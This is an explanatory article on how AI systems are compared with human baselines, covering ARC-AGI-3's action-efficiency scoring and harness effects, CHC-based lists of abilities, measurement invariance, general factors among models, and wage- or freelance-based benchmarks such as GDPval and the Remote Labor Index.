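ARC Prize scores machines on a different scale, called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If *h* is the human baseline for a level, in actions, and *a* is the number of actions the machine used to complete it, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%.

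An action is a key press or click that affects the game, and thinking doesn't count. For a level with a human baseline of 10 actions, the scores look like this:

| Machine's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 115% (156% without the cap) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 1% |

Without the squaring, a machine that used twice as many actions as the baseline would still score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a maximum score of 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum as 115%.

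Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The score for an environment can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In an environment with five levels, a machine that completes the first four can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. The final score is the average across environments and can't exceed 100%.

Very different machines can therefore get the same score. A machine that completes every level with 41% more actions than the baseline scores 50%, and so does one that matches the baseline in half of the environments and completes no levels in the others.

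### The median of those who finished

The baseline for each level was originally the number of actions the second-best person took. ARC Prize found that this gave too much weight to luck, since in at least one game a blind early choice could prevent a player from taking the shortest route. It changed the baseline to the median player's count and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. It estimated that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores.

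This is the median only among people who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values, so the baseline is 40. The six people who didn't finish have no effect on it. If they counted, the median person would be someone who failed the level. A machine that takes 40 actions scores 100%, because it matches the baseline, and it has beaten seven of the ten people and tied with an eighth.

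Each median leaves out people who gave up on the level because they have no action count for completing it. ARC Prize could still report, next to each median, the share of people who finished. The omission matters most in the later levels, where fewer players remain and the weights are highest.

The change to the median also makes no difference when only two or three people finish a level, because the baseline still comes from the second-best person. In five of the 25 public environments, only two or three people completed the final level. If ARC Prize calculated its baselines from the published plays, the baselines for those levels stayed the same.

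ARC Prize calculates a separate median for each level, so the person who sets the baseline can change from one level to the next. Perhaps nobody matched the baseline on every level of an environment, just as there may be nobody who can do everything on a list of things most people can do.

### What the average person would score

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. It gives this figure alongside model scores for the public environments but doesn't show the calculation. OpenAI was defending its model's performance, so it had an interest in a low human score. The estimate is still plausible, because the 42% of attempts that ended in a full solve could earn up to 100% and the others earned partial credit for any levels completed, while people who needed more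 actions than the baseline lost marks.

Other estimates vary widely. momom2, a forum commenter, estimated a human average of between 40% and 80% from the paper's graphs, with help from the AI model Claude. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claimed that humans "reliably score >90%". The public data contradict this. No public environment has more than ten levels, and missing only the last of ten levels limits the score to 45/55, or 82%. A score above 90% therefore requires completing every level, which people failed to do in 58% of their attempts.

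momom2 also objected to the contrast between humans at 100% and AI systems below 1%, calling it "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The two figures do measure different things. An environment adds to the human figure if two people solve it, however many actions they need, whereas a machine loses marks for every action above the baseline. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the average person would score about 48% on the machines' scale. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the harder semi-private environments, which ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. The gap between people and machines was real, but the comparison made it look about twice as large as it was.

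Another complaint from momom2 was that the scoring penalizes anything below human level and hides anything above it. ARC Prize says squaring distinguishes nearly human efficiency from wasteful play, and the cap protects against freak results. These are good reasons, but a machine far more efficient than humans still can't score above 100%, so its lead is visible only in the action counts.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, a limit that people didn't face. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped at level 2 also can't score on later levels, which it might have played well.

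### The harness and GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's standard harness gives a model each frame of the game as text, and the only instructions are that it is playing a game and should try to win. The model has no tools, but its visible reply carries over to the next turn, so it can use the reply to keep notes.

OpenAI found that this harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and, instead of cutting off long histories, summarised them, which it calls compaction. With both changes, the model's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

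ARC Prize hired researchers to build special harnesses around three public environments, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but stayed at 0% on another. This gave ARC Prize a reason to distrust special harnesses, since it didn't want to measure how much human ingenuity had gone into them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a similar argument from Chollet, that a true AGI shouldn't need task-specific human guidance when ordinary people manage without it.

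That is a good argument against a harness containing strategies for these games, but a weaker one against OpenAI's settings, which the company also uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Chollet seems to accept the distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

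When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private environments with two harnesses. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning between turns and uses compaction, while the standard harness relies on the model's own notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores at six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
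|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's results more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

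OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is therefore with Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

Testing people cost less than running Astra. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private environments, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per environment attempted, before bonuses.

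### Equal conditions for people and machines

ARC Prize says that people and AI systems received identical information. Both had the same prompt and list of available actions, but people saw a picture and could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. A person who forgot their reasoning after every key press and had only their own notes would have the same information about the game, but would probably play much worse. In this respect, the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions that people had.

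Tools can give the machine an advantage instead. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize notes that the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it attributes these results to the model and its tools together. A fairer comparison would either remove the tools or give people similar ones. Removing them makes sense when measuring the model's own reasoning, but someone deciding whether to use the system at work would want to include them.

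Previous experience is harder to equalise. People saw each environment for the first time, but they had seen other games. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public environments. In 37 of 144 successful runs, the players compared something in the game with something they already knew. One person thought an object might be a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games.

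Machines can have much more specific practice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less. This difference is a reason to ask whether the model had special training, though it doesn't prove that it did. If a person had played thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize could hardly treat them as a first-time player.

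### What a human baseline should report

LeGris and colleagues warn that average scores aren't an absolute measure of human ability. They expect the averages might change if people earned more for correct answers only, worked under greater time pressure or came from a broader population. To make a baseline useful, researchers should therefore state how they recruited people, what they paid them for, how much time and how many attempts they allowed, and whose results they left out.

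A human baseline can depend heavily on which people and games are excluded. Liu and colleagues recruited people online and admitted only those who completed a practice game within ten minutes. They allowed up to an hour per environment, ended the session if someone gave up, and analysed only completed games. That makes sense for studying how people learn the rules, but the results would be useless as a human baseline, because counting only completed games makes the success rate 100%.

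Incentives should match what the test measures. ARC Prize paid people for solving environments but compared them with machines on how many actions they used. In a 90-minute session with $5 for each success, it makes more sense to try things quickly than to think carefully before every move. People might use fewer actions if they were paid to do so. The models weren't told how ARC Prize would score them either, but they had no timed session to rush through.

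If tools or formats might affect the result, researchers can report results under several conditions. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares people with models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-1. The models received the puzzles as text and as images, with and without tools for running Python code. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both of its harnesses.

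A baseline also needs a margin of error, especially when only about ten people try each task. For sp80, which two of 12 people solved, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 2% to 48%. Even for r11l, which all ten people solved, it runs from 69% to 100%. The overall success rate of 42% is more precise. Its margin would be about ±5 percentage points if every attempt were independent, but it is probably wider because the same people played several environments.

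## Choosing tasks from human intelligence tests

ARC-AGI consists of a few kinds of puzzle, but a test of general intelligence needs a much wider range of tasks. Psychologists have spent more than a century classifying human abilities, and two of the main proposals for measuring AGI start from their results.

### How psychologists find abilities

Psychologists give many tests to the same people and work out how strongly each pair of tests correlates. Suppose that four tests give these (invented) correlations:

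| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Mental rotation | Paper folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| General knowledge | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mental rotation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Paper folding | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and later researchers found it across many test batteries and populations. The tests also form clusters, because the two verbal tests correlate more with each other than with the two spatial ones.

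Factor analysis explains such a table by supposing that a few unobserved abilities lie behind the scores. With only one ability, the model is

score on test *i* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × ability + error.

Here α*ᵢ* is the expected score for someone of average ability, and λ*ᵢ*, the loading, is how much the score rises with ability. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. In the invented table, this sum, called the first component, accounts for 55% of the variation. The second component contrasts the verbal tests with the spatial tests and accounts for 25%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as typical for the first component in real human data, where it is known as the general factor, or g.

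In 1993, John Carroll published a survey of factor-analytic studies that arranged abilities in three layers. The top layer is g, the middle layer contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned), and the bottom layer contains narrow abilities such as induction. Psychologists combined this hierarchy with work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC. *A Definition of AGI* calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though it also cites the theory's critics. It reports that almost all major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards CHC designs by the 2000s.

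Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy that causes people to do well on every test. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small processes, which would make their scores correlate without any common cause. Another theory is that abilities help one another grow during childhood. Krakauer notes that g-factors from independently constructed test batteries correlate above 0.95. That makes g a very stable summary of test scores, but the finding could fit all three theories.

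Whichever theory is right, factor analysis works from differences between people, so it can't find an ability that everyone has to exactly the same degree.

### Two lists of ten

*A Definition of AGI* adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. It divides each ability into narrower ones and gives sample tasks. One reasoning question asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. One working-memory task is to add a number to a short list and then reverse the list.

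Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and let graders use the best tests available at the time, rather than treating the samples as a fixed test. The definition can therefore stay useful after any one dataset becomes outdated. However, two graders may disagree about whether a system has solved a task, which an operationalisation is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect graders to publish their own estimates, which others can judge.

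It is also uncertain how many people would pass. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the solution to a calculus problem. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to test abilities that educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. But they also say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which may again describe a composite that few individuals match.

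Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Their list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions (such as planning and resisting habitual responses)

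Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

Burnell and colleagues give more detailed instructions for testing these faculties than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Each task should target a particular ability, and testers should keep the tasks private and have an independent third party audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format and in difficulty for people. A representative sample of educated adults would then do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools.

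Most of this battery doesn't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill them. They have few tasks but do have a plan for a human baseline, and they criticize earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. *A Definition of AGI* has sample tasks and scores for two models (27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5) but no human baseline.

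The lists also differ in what they cover.

| | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| School subjects | Three of the ten abilities | Spread across perception, memory, reasoning and problem solving |
| Motor skill | Left out, apart from moving a pointer such as a mouse | Part of generation |
| Touch | Left out | Mentioned as useful, but not set out in detail |
| Speed | One of the ten abilities | Measured for every faculty, but not a faculty itself |
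| Social cognition | Spread across knowledge, vision and reasoning | One of the ten faculties |
| Metacognition | No separate ability, though making things up counts against memory retrieval | One of the ten faculties |

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The same reasoning could exclude speed, which depends partly on the computer a model runs on. Burnell and colleagues don't make speed a faculty, partly for this reason, though they add that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. CHC includes speed because people differ in it, and Hendrycks and colleagues give it as much weight as reasoning.

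The difference is even larger for social cognition. In *A Definition of AGI*, theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) is worth 2% of the score, half as much as transcribing speech. Recognising emotions in faces counts as part of describing images. A machine that couldn't negotiate or work with others might lose very few points. In Burnell and colleagues' scheme, cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception belong to a separate faculty, so the same machine's weakness would be visible.

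Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty will be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. This effect would be a good reason to put a faculty on the list, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show that it exists. Until then, whether to count social cognition as one faculty or as a small part of several others is largely a matter of judgement.

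### Abilities that everyone has

People who make intelligence tests want questions that separate one person from another, so they have little reason to keep a question that everyone passes.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of people pass an item, and that a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average score is *p*. The average squared score is also *p*, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance, which measures how much people differ, is therefore

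*p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

This is 0.25 when half of the people pass, 0.09 when 90% pass, about 0.01 when 99% pass and zero when everyone passes.

An item that almost everyone passes varies too little to correlate strongly with most other items. If 99% of people pass one item and 50% pass another, the correlation between them can't exceed about 0.10, even if everyone who fails the easy item also fails the hard one. Statisticians can correct for different pass rates, but the corrections depend on the few people who fail, and a sample of 200 would contain only about two of them.

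An ability that nearly everyone has therefore hardly shows up in the data behind CHC. This does little harm when a psychologist tests people, because the psychologist can safely assume they have the ability, but a machine may lack it.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight language models with published human results on 13 psychological tasks. One task used stories in which a character has a false belief about where something is. People answered 98.3% of the main questions correctly, and the models averaged 77.2%. If the task is treated as a single right-or-wrong question, the variance is 0.017 among people and 0.176 among models, so it is almost useless for ranking people but separates models about ten times as well.

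The models did even worse on the check questions, with 29.6% correct against 67.3% for people, so some may have failed the false-belief questions for reasons other than lacking the idea of a false belief. Only two of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored below the human average on the false-belief questions. Hou and colleagues didn't test closed models, which include many of the most capable ones.

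*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a larger gap in a search task. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people who could see a record of their moves averaged 0.981 out of 1. Ten models also had the full record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. The human sample is small and newer models may do better. But an intelligence test for adults would have little reason to check whether they can use a list of boxes they have already opened.

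Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they took their list of abilities from CHC but didn't limit themselves to questions on which people's scores differ. Their sample questions include naming common objects, saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete and remembering a conversation from the day before. Nearly every adult can do these things. Remembering earlier conversations belongs to long-term memory storage, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, so the battery did reveal that these models lacked an ability nearly all adults have.

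Burnell and colleagues can reply differently, because they didn't rely only on differences between healthy people. A brain injury can remove one ability and leave another intact, which shows that the two are separate even if every healthy person has both. For example, someone whose ability to learn facts is damaged may still be able to learn a skill. Burnell and colleagues also ask for some tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

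These replies show that a list based on human psychology can include universal abilities, but they don't show that it includes all the important ones. Studies of patients with brain injuries reveal only the abilities that an injury can remove while leaving others intact. Tasks chosen because machines fail them reflect failures researchers already know about, such as the trouble with folding laundry and opening doors often used to illustrate Moravec's paradox, so they can miss abilities that nobody has thought to test.

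Easy tasks also need a different kind of score, because a machine's error rate on them is more informative than its rank among people. Burnell and colleagues rank a machine by the percentage of people it outperforms. Suppose people have a 98.3% chance of answering each of 14 questions correctly, and the answers are independent. About 79% of people will get every question right and 19% will make one mistake. A machine that makes one mistake will outperform only the remaining 2%, even though it got 93% of the questions right.

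### When equal scores mean different things

If two people are equally good at maths but one reads English poorly, that person will probably score lower on a test of word problems in English. The test lacks measurement invariance, the condition that equal scores mean equal ability in two groups.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use William Meredith's 1993 definition. If *X* is the set of scores, ξ is the ability and *g* is the group, then invariance requires

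*F*(*X* | ξ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ),

where *F* is the distribution of scores. In other words, once someone's ability is known, their group gives no further information about what they will score. In the factor model, this means that α*ᵢ*, λ*ᵢ* and the errors behave the same way in both groups. Researchers often settle for weaker versions, such as equal loadings. But *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that equal loadings aren't enough to compare average scores between people and models. The α*ᵢ* must match too, or the equivalent thresholds for questions with ordered answers.

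Training on the test is the most obvious way for invariance to fail. If a model can solve half of the problems of some kind but has memorised the answers to 60% of the test, it will score

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

A person who scores 80% on a test they have never seen can probably solve about 80% of similar problems. A model may get the same score because its training data included the test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for this contamination by rewording the questions or asking similar ones. This catches a model that has memorised exact answers, but not one that has practised on thousands of questions of the same kind. Private tests make leaks less likely, though companies can still train on the format once they know it. Hou and colleagues used published materials and didn't test for contamination, so it could have raised the models' scores. Contamination is less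 likely to explain the results on tasks where the models did badly.

A model may also solve a task differently from the way people do. Hou and colleagues used digit span, a standard test of working memory in which people repeat a list of digits from memory, but the digits were still in the models' input when they answered.

| Task | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nine digits in order | 32.7% | 75.0% |
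| Repeat three digits backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |

The models do far better than people on one task and far worse on the other, so no single level of working memory could describe them, and repeating a visible list only requires copying it. Hou and colleagues therefore say that these results don't measure memory capacity.

Haznitrama and colleagues faced the same problem in their search task, and argue that it still measures part of working memory. In people, working memory involves both holding information and using it. Models that are given a record of their moves only have to use it. The argument is reasonable, but the score then measures only one of the two abilities it measures in people. People struggled mainly to remember, while models struggled to use the information they were shown. When the researchers added text to the picture, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989, although the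 text contained no new information about the game.

Burnell and colleagues say that they care about what a system can accomplish, not how. This seems right if only the task itself matters, since a machine that can always look at the digits has no need to remember them. But a digit test is meant to indicate performance on many other tasks, and which ones it indicates depends on how the digits were reproduced. Someone who can repeat nine digits from memory will probably cope with long spoken directions, while a program that copied the digits from a page might not.

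A strong ability can also hide a weak one, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". If a model can't store long-term memories, its users may paste everything it needs into a large context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A model that often misremembers facts may search the web for them. These methods work well on a short test, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a context window won't scale to work that builds up over weeks.

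People also use workarounds, such as shopping lists, so it would be odd to ban them completely. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving people the same tools as the machine. That makes the comparison fairer but doesn't reveal the weakness the tools hide. As they point out, a history quiz with web access measures searching instead of memory.

The form of the answer can also change the result. Hou and colleagues asked models to bet one or two sweets on their own answers, to test whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time but always bet low. In a second run with 51 models, the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels. Thirty models picked the same letter on at least 90% of bets regardless of what it stood for, so the test was mostly measuring a bias towards a label.

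The results on confidence were also mixed. Hou and colleagues calculated the chance that a correct answer would have a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This was 0.714 for people and 0.573 for models. But a language model also assigns a probability to each possible answer, and in the 41 models with enough data these probabilities scored 0.763. The models were therefore worse than people at recognising their own mistakes when judged by their confidence ratings, but slightly better when judged by these probabilities.

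The usual checks on a test may not catch such problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models took a human personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and the five traits the questionnaire measures in people didn't emerge from their answers. Yet the questionnaire scored well on a standard measure of whether its items agree with one another. Ability tests differ from personality tests, but they often rely on the same measure.

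Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop tests for AI instead. They doubt that a test measures the same thing even in different models. MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry, so training a model on law will raise its average score more than training it on chemistry. They argue that it would be absurd to say that learning law made the model more generally intelligent. They don't object to using such tests to rank models.

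Their recommendation goes too far for AGI, because anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people has to compare machines with people on something. But their argument does limit what the comparison shows. A tester can report that a system repeated digits as well as the median adult, but needs further evidence to say that it has the median adult's working memory.

### General factors in AI models

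Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses this method and describes the analogy with psychology as mathematical, not cognitive.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early studies. The first analysed 29 models and found several factors. The largest, comprehension, accounted for 33% of the variance the tests shared. The second, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in 2024, found one factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. According to Krakauer, they used 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

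Studies from 2026 also find a large first factor, though its size varies. *AGC-Bench* (2026) looked at creativity, which Burnell and colleagues had left off their list of faculties because it is hard to measure objectively.

| Study | Models | What they were tested on | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 common benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
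| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | 39% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and coding | 90% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with one another or with the 40–60% found in people, because the studies used somewhat different methods and the number of tests affects the percentage. Even if the tests are unrelated, the first component must account for at least 20% of the variance with five tests and at least about 8% with 13. The choice of tests probably has a larger effect. Hou and colleagues used tasks that psychologists designed to measure different things, whereas benchmarks of maths, science and coding may overlap a good deal.

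Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened since companies began releasing models specialised in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next period, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. But the last group contains only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. Krakauer says that such a small group can't confirm a second factor. When he analysed all the models together, the first component stayed above 90%. The larger studies by Haznitrama and colleagues and *AGC-Bench* also found a strong factor, so its decline is hard to establish.

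### What the factor means for related models

Krakauer writes that, in strictly psychometric terms, AI models have general intelligence, because a model that does better on one test usually does better on the others. But this correlation is only weak evidence of how much a model can do. If we tested 50 pocket calculators, some with faulty circuits, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the better calculators would do better on every test. The scores might therefore show a very strong general factor, even though nobody would call the calculators generally intelligent.

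The factor may also arise because newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes tests correlate across a sample that mixes old and new models. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to 14 for a similar reason, since both increase with age. When Krakauer estimated how much each score rose with release date and removed that trend, the first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance. Release date therefore explains some of the pattern, but not most of it.

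Model size is another possible explanation for the common factor. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count. After they removed the effect of size from every task, the component still accounted for 27% of the variance, down from 39%. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may together measure little more than the computing power used in training, which depends on both model size and the amount of data. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor achievement, because it resembled learned knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

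The models are also related to one another. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the about 4,500 models on one leaderboard came from a small number of original models. Testing 40 versions of the same model is more like testing 40 siblings than 40 strangers. Different companies also train their models on much of the same internet text. Hou and colleagues partly addressed the problem by grouping their 54 models into 23 families and calculating margins of error from whole families. This helps account for similarities within families, but it can't show what models would be like if companies had trained them on entirely different data.

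The selection problem also affects the choice of tasks. When every leading model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, the scores hardly vary and researchers replace it with a harder one. Scores also don't vary on a task that every model fails. If no model in the sample can store long-term memories, a test of that ability will contribute nothing to the general factor, however important the ability is. So even if a factor accounts for 90% of the variance between models on the chosen tests, the models could all share the same serious weakness.

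When choosing tasks based on human psychology, it may matter more whether machine abilities fall into the same groups as human ones. Hou and colleagues sorted their tasks into five categories of human ability, such as working memory and social reasoning. They checked whether a model's scores on some tasks in a category helped predict its scores on the others, beyond what the general factor predicted. Using the categories reduced the prediction error by 3%, which was within the margin of error, and about 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well.

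To test whether their method could have detected real groups, Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about as strong as those in one set of human data. The correct grouping beat at least 95% of random ones in 97 of 100 simulations. This makes the negative result more convincing, though the estimate of the groups' strength in people came from only five tasks. On those tasks, the groups looked stronger in people than in models, but the difference was within the margin of error. The correlation between digit span and n-back, a task that involves spotting when a letter repeats one from a few steps earlier, was 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models.

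If this holds for other models and tasks, it is a problem for both lists of ten. Averaging a person's scores on several memory tasks is useful partly because someone who does well on one will probably do well on the others. A machine's average may combine largely unrelated abilities, so a good score would give little reason to expect success on a new memory task. The tester would need to include more tasks for each faculty and report their scores separately.

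Researchers can investigate these groupings in models in ways that would be impossible with people. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can train a model further on a test task or control what data it learns from. If training a model to reverse lists of digits also improved its n-back score but not its vocabulary score, that would be evidence that the two memory tasks share something in the model, and a better reason to group them than their correlation in people.

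## Choosing tasks from paid work or from all possible problems

A tester can take the tasks from the work people do for money instead of listing human faculties. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) connects this definition with a 2005 proposal by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid".

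The definition is attractive because many people care about AGI for its effect on jobs. It also avoids arguments about what counts as thinking, since a client's willingness to pay shows that the result is worth something. But a tester has to decide what "most" means. Suppose an economy has 100 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year and 25 lawyers who earn $160,000. A machine that outperforms all of the lawyers and none of the cleaners does 57% of the work measured by wages, but 20% measured by the number of workers.

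### Sampling occupations and projects

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI chose their tasks mainly by wages. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. They had GPT-4o label every task in a US government database of jobs as digital or not, and required at least 60% of an occupation's tasks to be digital, giving more weight to important and frequent ones. They ended up with 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

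People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the product a professional made in response. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human product with the models' products without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the launch results from late 2025, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the human's or better.

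Opus 4.1 was further from matching the experts than 47.6% suggests, because ties count in the model's favour. A model exactly as good as the experts would score 60% if graders called 20% of comparisons ties, since it would also win half of the remaining 80%. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and the blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues found roughly linear improvement across successive OpenAI models, so current models probably score well above 47.6%.

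*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) samples freelance projects instead of occupations. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and kept 240 of an initial 550. The work includes 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as meeting the brief at least as well as the professional's.

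The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had reached 8.3% and 15.8%. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5 at 16.1%. Some of the increase probably came from a better harness. The launch agents could spend up to $30 per project, whereas Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent criticising its work until the work was satisfactory or the money ran out.

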